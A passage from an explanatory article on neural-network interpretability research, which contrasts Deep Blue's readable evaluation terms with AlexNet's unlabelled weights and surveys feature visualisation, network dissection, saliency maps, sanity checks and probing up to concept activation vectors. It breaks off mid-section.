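# How researchers try to read the inside of neural networks, from AlexNet to 2026

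## Why Deep Blue can be read and AlexNet cannot

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by multiplying and adding a very large number of stored values. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets these values by adjusting them until the outputs fit a large stock of examples. The people who run it end up with a program that works but that they cannot explain. Interpretability research tries to explain what the parts of a trained network respond to, how they combine, and why a particular input leads to a particular output. Researchers were asking these questions long before 2012, when AlexNet, a network for recognising photographs, won a major contest by a wide margin. Much of artificial intelligence then switched to neural networks, and the same questions came to apply to that work.

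Most earlier programs did not raise the problem of how to read them. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran on rules that people had written. Murray Campbell, one of its designers, recalled in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that machine learning was then too primitive to help the team much. In the same interview he called modern neural networks "very black box", and asked how anyone can trust a recommendation from a system that cannot explain it. Deep Blue and AlexNet are useful to compare because their owners had complete access to both machines and could print out every number in them.

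### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue followed a scheme that the mathematician Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. The program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on to a chosen depth. Each line ends in a position, which a formula called the evaluation function scores, usually in hundredths of a pawn. The program then works backwards from these scores, taking the highest where it is to move and the lowest where the opponent is to move, since a good opponent would pick that reply. Suppose move A allows two replies that lead to scores of +60 and −10, and move B allows two that lead to +20 and +15. Then A is worth −10 and B is worth +15, so the program plays B, even though A could lead to the highest score.

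Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the machine's chess chips, reports in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that it did this with 480 of them, searching a sustained 200 million positions a second and close to 40 billion for each move. It followed ordinary lines about 12 turns deep, counting each side's turn separately, and lines full of captures, checks and other forcing moves to about 40. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, in *Deep Blue* (2001), attribute the victory partly to the single-chip search engine, the parallel hardware, the extra depth on selected lines and a complex evaluation function.

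Most of Deep Blue's chess knowledge was in the part that scored positions. The 1997 chips could recognise several thousand patterns. The Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006) gives the number as "eight thousand maybe", while Hsu, in his own interview, spoke of about 3,000 terms; the two men may have been counting different things. The patterns were ones commonly described in chess books: pins, passed pawns, trapped pieces, a rook on the seventh rank, the soundness of the pawns around a king. Each pattern had a value, and a position's score combined the values of its pieces and of all the patterns present.

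People set most of the values by hand. Campbell told the Computer History Museum that the team started with guesses based on their experience with an earlier machine. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin played against the computer day after day and reported every move that looked wrong to him, including moves it had only considered. Campbell spent most of his time finding out which term or part of the search had caused the problem. Automatic tuning played a small part. According to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), the team compared the machine's choices with grandmasters' moves, and when a poor match suggested that some concept was too crude, a person worked out what was missing.

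The values were often rough guesses, but anyone could see what each one was for. One number, for example, was there because a pinned knight is worth less than a free one.

### How AlexNet labels a photograph

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) built AlexNet at the University of Toronto and described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained it to sort new photographs into 1,000 categories, from leopards to container ships, using 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection that people had sorted by what the pictures show.

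The working unit is the neuron, a very small piece of arithmetic. In the notation of Krizhevsky and colleagues, a neuron with three inputs first computes a total

x = w₁f(z₁) + w₂f(z₂) + w₃f(z₃)

and then outputs f(x). The terms f(z₁), f(z₂) and f(z₃) are the outputs of three earlier neurons. The multipliers w₁, w₂ and w₃ are weights, the numbers that training sets; a weight may be negative, in which case the input counts against the neuron. The function f in AlexNet is as plain as it could be: it leaves a positive total alone and turns a negative one into zero. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation on that input.

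AlexNet has 650,000 neurons and 60 million weights, arranged in eight layers. The first layer takes in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, and each later layer takes its input from the one before. The first five layers are convolutional. Each neuron in them responds to only a small patch of the layer's input, and neurons at different places share a set of weights, called a filter, so a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears. The first layer has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels. The last three layers are fully connected, so each neuron takes in every output of the previous layer. The final layer produces 1,000 scores, one for each category, and a formula called the softmax converts them into probabilities that sum to one.

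Much of the later research depends on treating the activations of one layer, listed in order, as a point in space. If a layer has three neurons that output 2, 0 and 1, its point is (2, 0, 1). A layer of 4,096 neurons gives a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction in such a space gives each neuron a fixed weight. How far the point (2, 0, 1) lies along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) is found by multiplying each output by its weight and adding the results: 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The direction (1, 0, 0) corresponds to the first neuron alone. Researchers also study other directions because a property of the picture might correspond to a mixture of neurons rather than to any single one.

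Training starts from small random weights. The program runs a batch of 128 photographs through the network and computes a loss, L, which is large when the network gave the correct category a low probability. Calculus then yields, for each weight w, the slope ∂L/∂w: how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly and the rest stayed put. Every weight moves a small step downhill,

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

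where η sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent. AlexNet's version added a momentum term, so that steps in a consistent direction built up speed, and a slight constant pull of all weights towards zero. Then came the next 128 photographs. Some 90 passes through the collection make about 840,000 such steps, which took two graphics cards five to six days.

AlexNet worked better than anything before it. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that on the test pictures of the 2010 ImageNet contest, the network's first choice was wrong 37.5% of the time, and the right answer was missing from its top five choices 17.0% of the time. In the 2012 contest, an entry that averaged the predictions of seven such networks had a top-five error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which did not use a deep network.

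### One chess term and one weight

One example is a rook on an open file, a column of the chessboard with no pawns on it. Beginners' books advise putting a rook there, and chess programs had long given a bonus for it. Benjamin objected that this often gains nothing, because the opponent puts a rook on the same file and the rooks are traded. It can be better to stack pieces behind one's own pawn on a closed file and keep the option of opening it at a good moment. Hsu had not met the idea in that form. He told the Computer History Museum that he built a detector for it into the new chip, with a bonus attached.

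The rule contributes directly to the score. During a full evaluation, the chip scans the board one file at a time. Where the pieces match a pattern, the circuit looks up the corresponding number in one of about forty small memories, and a tree of adders sums the results. This takes 11 clock cycles, about half a millionth of a second. If the bonus were, for illustration, 20 hundredths of a pawn, a position with the option would score that much higher, before any adjustment for the stage of the game, and the search would carry the difference back towards the move on the board. If the bonus were raised to 30, one could say in advance which positions would gain and by how much. Hsu, one of the designers, judged from memory that the bonus had influenced the second game of the 1997 match, where Deep Blue lined up its pieces on a file that was still closed and Kasparov had to defend for hours. Nobody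 measured how much the bonus contributed, but it was a definite term whose effect people could debate.

Suppose one of the 16.8 million weights connecting AlexNet's sixth layer to its seventh is 0.01, and on a photograph of a leopard the sixth-layer neuron at one end of it outputs 2. Their product, 0.02, is added to the total of the seventh-layer neuron at the other end, along with 4,095 other products. If that total is positive, the 0.02 passes through another 1,000 weights to the 1,000 category scores. If the weight leading to "leopard" is 0.03, the leopard score rises by 0.0006. On another photograph the total may be negative, and then the first weight has no effect on the scores.

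Every step of that calculation is exact, but it doesn't explain what the 0.01 is for, because that depends on what the two neurons stand for, and neither has a label. The sixth-layer neuron adds up 9,216 weighted inputs, which are also unlabeled, and tracing those back leads to more unlabeled neurons all the way down to the pixels. A neuron's position in its layer is arbitrary too. If two neurons in the same layer swap places and keep their weights, the network computes exactly what it did before. If the network is trained again from different random numbers, the new neuron 1,207 will generally have nothing to do with the old one.

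Someone who wanted to know how Deep Blue worked could ask Hsu or Benjamin, or read the code. AlexNet's makers published its number of layers, filter sizes and training procedure, but this describes only the form of the computation, and would be the same if the network had been trained on X-rays. The description doesn't explain how the network tells a leopard from a jaguar, because no person decided how it should.

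Gradient descent also doesn't require the evidence for leopards to sit in one place. Each step adjusts all the weights together in whatever way lowers the loss, and a hundred weights that each contribute a little work as well as one that contributes a lot. One of AlexNet's training techniques further encouraged the network to spread the evidence out. The program switched off a random half of the neurons in two of the fully connected layers at every step, so the network could not depend on any single neuron being available. A single weight may therefore contribute a little to recognizing many different things.

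AlexNet's size is a serious obstacle to reading it because its parts have no labels. The network has 60 million weights, compared with Deep Blue's 8,000 evaluation features, and reading them all at one per second would take almost two years. If the weights were labelled, the full list would still be tedious, but a researcher could look up the part they needed. Without labels, they have no index to show them where to begin. Deep Blue remained readable even though it examined 40 billion positions for a single move, because it applied the same labelled rules to each one.

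### What Deep Blue's designers could not foresee

Deep Blue's makers could read its parts and still be surprised by its moves, because no one could foresee the result of applying even a plain scoring rule to forty billion positions. Campbell told the Computer History Museum that many times the team was upset by a move, took it for a bug, investigated at length and found that any other move would have lost or made the position much worse.

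The designers could reconstruct the reason for a move afterwards. The best-known case is move 37 of the second game in 1997. Kasparov expected a computer to play its queen to b6 and grab material. Deep Blue moved a bishop to e4 instead, and Kasparov found this so hard to explain that he suggested human players had been making the moves. Schaeffer and Plaat write in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that the explanation was obvious to programmers, since the queen move won material but gave Kasparov a good deal in return, and all of that lay within the machine's search. The detailed logs, which IBM released only after retiring the machine, according to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, support the programmers' explanation. The chess programmer Robert Hyatt, who posts as hyatt, reprinted the entry for that move in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*.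 The queen move scored 53 at a depth of nine turns and 55 at ten. At eleven it dropped to 32 and the bishop move scored 37, so the machine played the bishop move.

Deep Blue also had real bugs, even though its rules were readable. Shortly before the match, a tuning run indicated that all the values for king safety should be higher. Hsu told the Computer History Museum that the team raised them so far that bad cases all hit the same ceiling, and the machine could no longer tell a very exposed king from an extremely exposed one. He blamed this for an odd pawn advance in front of Deep Blue's own king in the first game. Search made such faults hard to notice. In Campbell's experience, the program could play reasonable chess even with horrendous errors in its code.

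At the end of that first game Deep Blue, in a losing position, was about to make a rook move that would have prolonged the game, but at the last second it switched to a different rook move that lost at once. Campbell says in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, a radio report by Foo (2014), that "due to a bug in the program, unfortunately, it had played a random move". Passages of Hsu's book, quoted by forum members in Hyatt's thread, also attribute the move to a bug. They say that it involved the handling of the clock, that it had already cost a smaller version of the machine a pawn in a training game, and that Joseph Hoane, the team's programmer, fixed it that night. Campbell had heard that the strong analysts in Kasparov's camp sat up the same night looking for the logic behind a move that had none. Kasparov's spokesman relayed that Kasparov found the idea that the move affected his later play ridiculous.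 Anyone who interprets a machine from outside risks finding reasons that don't exist, so a plausible explanation of a network needs a test that it could fail.

### Four questions to ask of any explanation

Comparing Deep Blue with AlexNet suggests questions we can ask about every method since 2012 to judge whether someone has used it to read a neural network.

Deep Blue's designers named each part before they built its circuit. Training a network produces parts without names, so a researcher has to propose a name for a part and show that it holds on inputs that weren't used to choose it. The part may be a neuron, a direction among activations, or a group of components that work together.

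Deep Blue's behaviour was only partly predictable, even to its designers. They could say how much a given term in its evaluation function would add to the score of a given position, but they could not say what move the machine would play without running it. Expecting researchers to predict every output of a neural network would demand more than Deep Blue's designers could do.

Deep Blue could be changed on purpose, because Hsu had made the value of each positional feature separately adjustable from software. The team changed values between games during the 1997 match. The king-safety episode shows that an edit can have unintended effects as well as the intended one, so a fair test of an edit has to look for both.

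The two systems also differ in how much remains unexplained. Given enough time, Deep Blue's makers could in principle trace any move to the search, a term, a value or a bug. This holds for hand-written chess programs, but later ones learned their evaluation by training, and understanding those is a separate research problem. In 2012, almost all of AlexNet was unexplained. The exception was the first layer, where the weights line up with pixels, so the 96 filters can be printed as small coloured pictures. These filters hold about 35,000 of the network's 60 million weights.

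## 2012–2017: what single neurons in image networks respond to

When the 96 filters in AlexNet's first layer are printed as small colour pictures, most show stripes of various widths and angles, and others show blobs of colour. A striped filter gives a large output where the photograph has an edge at the same angle. Krizhevsky and colleagues split the network across two graphics cards and found that the 48 filters on one card were mostly insensitive to colour, while most of the 48 on the other responded to particular colours. This happened on every run, whatever the starting weights.

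Nobody can draw the second layer's filters this way. Each of the 256 filters has 5 × 5 × 48 weights, and the 48 weights at each point multiply the outputs of 48 first-layer filters, whereas first-layer weights multiply amounts of red, green and blue. One could print each filter as 48 grey squares, but a reader would have to combine 48 stripes and blobs in their head. Each third-layer filter takes the outputs of all 256 second-layer filters. Researchers therefore mostly stopped looking at a deep neuron's weights and looked at the pictures that made it active.

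Researchers usually describe all the neurons that share a filter as if they were one. Counted like that, AlexNet's fifth layer has 256 neurons.

### Collecting the pictures that excite a neuron most

The simplest method needs only a stock of photographs that the network did not train on. The researcher runs them all through the network, records the neuron's activation on each, and looks at the few with the highest values. Write φ(x) for the list of activations in a layer on picture x, and eᵢ for the direction that corresponds to neuron i alone. The method then finds

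x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩

where x ranges over the stock and the angle brackets stand for how far φ(x) lies along eᵢ. If the top nine photographs all show dogs, "dog" is a reasonable first guess.

A neuron that responds strongly to photographs of dogs may not be detecting dogs, since those photographs also tend to contain grass, collars and people. Zeiler and Fergus introduced a way to trace an activation back to the pixels that caused it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They took a photograph that activated the neuron, set every other activation in that layer to zero, and ran the network's operations in reverse, layer by layer.

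Some layers end in max-pooling, which keeps only the largest output in each small block of neighbours and discards its position. Zeiler and Fergus recorded these positions as the image passed through the network. Working backwards from an activation, they put each value back in its recorded position, with zeros around it. They then set negative values to zero, as the network itself does, and applied the layer's filters flipped vertically and horizontally. This spreads each value over the patch of inputs that fed it, in proportion to the weights. Repeating these steps down to the pixels produces a faint fragment of the photograph that highlights the structures that contributed most to the activation.

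The nine image patches that most strongly activated one fifth-layer neuron appeared to have little in common. The projections showed that the neuron was responding to the grass in the background, not the objects in front of it. Zeiler and Fergus also found that neurons in later layers responded to more complex features. Second-layer neurons responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, third-layer neurons to textures such as mesh, fourth-layer neurons to things like dogs' faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer neurons to whole objects, such as keyboards, in many positions.

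Zeiler and Fergus then applied the method to AlexNet and found two faults. The first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between. The second layer showed aliasing, false patterns caused by sampling a picture too coarsely, because the first-layer filters moved four pixels at a time. They shrank the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7, moved them two pixels at a time, and trained the new network from scratch. On the 2012 ImageNet validation pictures, the right answer was missing from the new network's top five choices 16.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for a single AlexNet. The new network also had fuller connections between some middle layers, so the first-layer changes may not account for the whole gain.

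This was a practical success, similar to how Joel Benjamin's complaints about odd moves led Deep Blue's team to a faulty term. But Zeiler and Fergus corrected faulty settings that AlexNet's makers had chosen by hand, and their pictures gave them no way to find and fix a wrong weight.

They also checked their projections by sliding a grey square over a photograph. When the square covered the structure shown in the projection, the neuron's activation dropped, which is good evidence that the neuron was responding to that structure. The same test showed that a strong response to one part of a picture doesn't mean the network's answer depends mainly on that part. In a photograph of a car, the strongest fifth-layer response was to lettering on the car, but the probability of the correct label depended most on the wheel.

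The projection also relies on max-pooling. In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues built networks without max-pooling and found that the projection failed to produce sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers.

### Building a picture by gradient ascent

Training holds the photographs fixed and adjusts the weights. Activation maximisation holds the weights fixed and adjusts the picture. It starts from random noise, computes how fast the neuron's activation a would rise if each pixel value rose slightly, and moves every pixel a small step uphill:

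x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

After many steps, the picture strongly activates the neuron. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert trace the idea to a 2009 report by Dumitru Erhan and colleagues. The procedure is useful because it can separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. If a neuron responds to dogs and not to grass, nothing pushes the procedure to draw grass.

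In practice, the plain version produces a picture of fine, meaningless speckle that nevertheless activates the neuron very strongly. An AlexNet-sized picture has about 150,000 pixel values, and the procedure can set them in any combination, including many that no camera would ever record. Nothing in training made the network respond sensibly to those. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had exploited the same weakness when they altered photographs by amounts too small to see and got AlexNet to label every one of them an ostrich. Pooling and filters that move several pixels at a time also contribute, because they give some pixels more influence than their neighbours, which creates a checkerboard pattern in the slopes. Olah and colleagues wrote that they did not fully understand why the speckle forms.

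Researchers reduce this speckle by restricting which pictures the procedure can produce. Blurring the picture at each step, or penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, removes speckle but also weakens real edges. Moving the picture slightly at random works well, because speckle has to line up exactly with the network's grid, while a picture of an ear still excites an ear neuron when it shifts a little. Olah and colleagues shifted the picture by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to five degrees and shifted it again before each of 2,560 steps. The strongest restriction is to search only among the outputs of a second network that has learned to make realistic pictures. The results look almost like photographs, but it is hard to tell which details come from the neuron and which from the second network.

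In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) at Google used gradient ascent to turn noise into images of whole categories. When they constrained neighbouring pixels to be correlated, the method produced recognisable bananas. Its images of dumbbells included a weightlifter's arm, perhaps because the training photographs rarely showed dumbbells without one. The network's error rate would not have revealed this association.

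In the method later called DeepDream, researchers choose a layer instead of a single neuron, then change an ordinary photograph to strengthen whatever activations the layer already has. A cloud that slightly activates bird neurons becomes a little more like a bird, which activates them more, until a detailed bird appears in the sky. The pictures give an impression of how abstract a layer's features are, but they reveal little about any one neuron because so many contribute to each picture.

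Olah and colleagues returned to studying single neurons, using GoogLeNet, a deeper network than AlexNet. For one neuron, gradient ascent produced an image that looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. They then generated several images at once, adding a reward for differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responded mainly to fur. They checked this interpretation against real photographs, which could have contradicted it, and found it broadly right. One photograph that activated the neuron showed a spoon with a colour and texture much like dog fur.

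Other neurons were hard to name, such as one that responded to cats' faces, foxes' faces and the bodies of cars. Olah and colleagues took such neurons, later called polysemantic, as a sign that neurons might not be the right parts of a network to name.

### Single neurons against random directions

Szegedy and colleagues had raised that doubt four years earlier. In the search for top pictures, they replaced the direction eᵢ with a random direction v, which mixes all the neurons in a layer with random weights, and collected the pictures with the highest ⟨φ(x), v⟩. These pictures had visible features in common, though they should have looked like a jumble if single neurons were special. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top pictures for one random direction were digits with a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the top photographs seemed to share as much for random directions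 as for single neurons. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that "it is the space, rather than the individual units" that carries the meaning.

If that were right, labelling neurons would have little point, since any of infinitely many other directions would do as well. But researchers had judged each direction by eye from a short row of pictures, and people are good at finding something in common among ten pictures. The survey *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) describes this as a major limitation of visualisation in general, because the people who invented a method are usually the ones who interpret its images by eye.

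In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used a score to determine what a neuron responds to, instead of judging by eye. They merged several collections of labelled pictures into one, Broden, with 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. In most of the pictures, people had labelled individual pixels. A black pixel on a cat's front leg, for example, counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

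For each neuron, they ran every picture through the network and found the activation that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions. They enlarged the neuron's map of activations to the size of the picture and marked the region M where it passed that level. Then they compared M with the region L that carries a given label, adding up over the whole collection:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

The score is the number of pixels shared by the neuron's region and the concept's region, divided by the number that either region covers. If a neuron marks 100 pixels, lamps cover 120, and 20 pixels belong to both, the score is 20/200, or 0.10. Bau and colleagues gave each neuron the label with the highest score and called it a detector if the score passed 0.04. "Detector" is therefore a loose term, since the neuron in this example would qualify even though 80 of its 100 marked pixels lie outside any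 lamp. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the counts but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

Slides for a workshop talk by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, give the counts for objects alone. In an AlexNet trained to recognise kinds of places, 81 of the 256 fifth-layer neurons matched an object, covering 40 different objects in total. In one trained on ImageNet, 49 neurons matched 21 objects. The first result is more surprising because the place network had neurons that matched cars and roads, even though its training labels were words like "kitchen" and "coast" and nobody had labelled cars or roads for it.

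People could describe more of the neurons than that. Human raters accepted a written description for 194 of the 256 fifth-layer neurons in the place network. They also accepted the automatic label for 71% of those neurons, while a second group of raters accepted the human description for 91%. Part of the gap arises because a neuron that responds to something Broden has no label for will score badly, however clear its meaning.

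To test the claim about random directions, Bau and colleagues rotated the axes of the fifth layer. Suppose a layer has one neuron for lamps and one for mountains, with outputs (3, 0) on a lamp and (0, 3) on a mountain. A new axis halfway between the two gives about 2.1 for either, and matches neither concept well. In the real test, each new axis mixed all 256 neurons. The rotation destroys no information, since the next layer could reverse it and the network would give the same answers. But the number of distinct concepts that the axes matched fell by 80%, when it should have stayed about the same if neurons were no better than random directions.

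Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks and again found a drop in interpretability. They also retrained the last three layers of a place-recognition network, which reached 51.9% accuracy on the original activations and 51.7% on rotated ones. A network can therefore be much harder to interpret without being noticeably worse at its task.

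The same paper suggests why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference. For some concepts, such as heads, the top pictures for the best rotated axis looked as consistent as those for a single neuron, but the axis had a lower overlap score across the whole collection. Top pictures show only a direction's strongest responses, where almost any direction can look consistent. Olah and colleagues similarly found that random directions in GoogLeNet often seemed meaningful, though less often than neurons did.

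On this evidence, neurons are better units to interpret than random directions, but a carefully chosen set of directions might be better still. Olah and colleagues admitted in 2017 that they had almost no idea how to choose such a set, and researchers spent much of the following decade looking for one. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues argued for going back to neurons.

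An overlap score also doesn't measure whether a neuron affects the network's answer. Bau, Zhu and colleagues later tested this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) by ablation, forcing chosen neurons to output zero. Their network could tell ski resorts from other places with 81.4% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The four most important neurons for this task, out of 512 in the last convolutional layer, had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree. Switching off those four reduced accuracy to 64.0%. Switching off the top twenty reduced it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 kinds of place barely changed.

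A neuron with a name and a measured effect begins to resemble one of Deep Blue's terms. Hsu could also have explained how his chip recognised a rook on a closed file, but researchers did not yet know how the snow neuron's inputs combined to pick out snow.

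## 2013–2019: heat maps, probes and the tests of both

A researcher has to look at many pictures before naming a neuron "snow". To find out why a network labelled one photograph "leopard", the researcher can instead start from that label and work out which pixels affected it. Researchers usually show the result as a heat map, or saliency map, which is a copy of the photograph where the brightness of each point represents that pixel's influence.

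### The slope of a score at each pixel

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from an imaginary network whose score for a category is just a weighted sum of the pixel values. In that case the size of each weight says how much its pixel matters. A deep network's score is much more complicated, but for pictures very close to a given photograph I₀ it behaves almost like a weighted sum, just as a short piece of a curve is almost straight. The weights of that sum are the slopes

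w = ∂S_c/∂I, taken at I = I₀

where S_c is the score for category c. Each pixel has three slopes, one per colour, and the heat map shows the largest of them, ignoring signs. The calculus is the same as in training, so a single backward pass through the network gives the slopes for every pixel. Simonyan and colleagues used the score from before the softmax, because a category's probability can also rise when the scores of other categories fall.

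"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" used its heat maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest, although its network had never been trained on object locations. The error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which did train on locations. The maps therefore contain information about where an object is.

A slope shows what would happen if a pixel changed slightly, which can differ from how much the pixel contributed. Suppose a score rises in step with a pixel's value until the value reaches 1, and then stays level. If the value is 2, the slope is zero, yet without the pixel the score would be one point lower. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe several later methods, including one that corrects this. Integrated gradients averages the slope along a path from a blank picture x̄ to the photograph x:

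IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct contribution of 1.

Grad-CAM, another of these methods, works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. It weights each filter's map of activations by the average slope of the category score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps together and sets negative values to zero. This produces a coarse map of the image regions that favour the category.

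### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used heat maps to compare two programs that recognised 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs. One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of program that summarises small local patterns in a picture and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. The two programs were almost equally good at recognising horses, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

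The heat maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes the final score backwards through the network, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron has a share of 4 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 3 and 1. The shares that reach the pixels still add up to the score.

On one photograph of a horse, the deep network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the older program's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had such a tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the pictures were collected automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse photographs often had watermarks. Nobody had noticed the problem in almost a decade of use. The accuracy figures did not reveal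 it because the test pictures had the same tags.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag, the older program no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the older program labelled it a horse. These edits are stronger evidence than the heat map because they could have shown that the tag made no difference.

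The deep network also had a shortcut, which went unnoticed when the heat maps were inspected by hand. The researchers found it by grouping similar maps automatically. They had made the pictures square by repeating the pixels at the edges, which usually gave pictures of aeroplanes plain blue borders. The network had learned to treat these borders as evidence of an aeroplane, and its output changed strongly when the researchers filled them differently.

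### What happens to a heat map when the weights are random

An edge detector is a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness in a photograph. Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that it produces a picture very similar to a convincing heat map, such as one that outlines a bird, without using the network at all.

Their main test replaced the weights of a trained network, Inception v3, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down. At each stage they recomputed the heat maps for the same photographs and measured how similar they were to the originals. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, produced maps that barely changed even when every weight was random. So did Guided Grad-CAM,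 which multiplies guided backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's.

A network stores what it has learned in its weights. If a heat map stays the same when all the weights are randomized, it depends only on the photograph and the arrangement of the layers, not on what the network learned. Such a map cannot show whether the network relied on the copyright tag or ignored it.

With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible after several stages, but the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the category, almost immediately lost all relation to the original. The outline survives because the method multiplies by the picture. When the starting point is a black picture, black pixels always get zero, so a white digit on a black background shows up whatever the weights are.

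In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the training pictures. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit were sensible evidence for the answer.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputed how general these failures are. It used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in these pictures, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. The original failure may therefore depend partly on the kind of picture. A map that passes the test can still be wrong about what mattered, because the test only checks whether the map depends on the network's weights.

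Heat maps are also limited because they show only locations. If a zebra's flank lights up, the network may have responded to the stripes, the colours or the outline.

### Training a probe to look for a property

A probe tests whether a chosen property can be read from a layer. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, froze a trained network, recorded the activations h of one layer on many labelled pictures, and trained a small classifier on them:

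probabilities = softmax(Wh + b)

Only the probe's weights W and b change during this training. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at different points in the network.

Suppose a layer has two neurons. On two indoor photographs they output (3, 2) and (1, 0), and on two outdoor photographs (2, 3) and (0, 1). No cut-off on either neuron alone separates the groups. The first neuron, for example, outputs 3 and 1 for the indoor photographs and 2 and 0 for the outdoor ones. A probe that doubles the first output and subtracts twice the second scores both indoor photographs 2 and both outdoor ones −2. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 that the photograph is indoors. The direction (2, −2) therefore represents "indoors", though neither neuron does so alone. A real test would use photographs that the probe hadn't been trained on.

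Alain and Bengio placed probes throughout ResNet-50, a deep image network, to predict the same 1,000 categories as the network. A probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error fell to 94% after the first block of layers, 76% after the seventh and 31% after the last. Later layers can't contain more information about the photograph than the pixels do, so the improvement means the network rearranges the information into a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

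They also probed an untrained network on handwritten digits. Its random layers reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%, so a probe can be very accurate on a network that has learned nothing.

### Did the network know, or did the probe learn?

With enough examples, a flexible probe could learn to recognise nouns and verbs by itself, using the network's activations only to identify each word. Its accuracy would then be little evidence that the network had learned any grammar. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself.

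They probed ELMo, a language network, for parts of speech, using 45 tags such as singular noun and plural noun. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it in every sentence. "Dog" might always be a verb. There is no grammar to find in these labels, so a probe can only succeed by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

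| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task but was far better at memorising, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe also memorised a good deal.

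Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags is due entirely to the probe. A network that makes each word easy to identify also makes the tags easier to memorise, so the control score partly measures the network.

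### Stripes and zebras

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, combined a probe with the slopes that heat maps use. To find out whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score, they collected pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two by their activations in one layer. The direction that points from the random side to the striped side is the concept activation vector, v. Then they calculated how fast the zebra score h rises when a photograph's activations f(x) move slightly in that direction:

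S = ∇h(f(x)) · v

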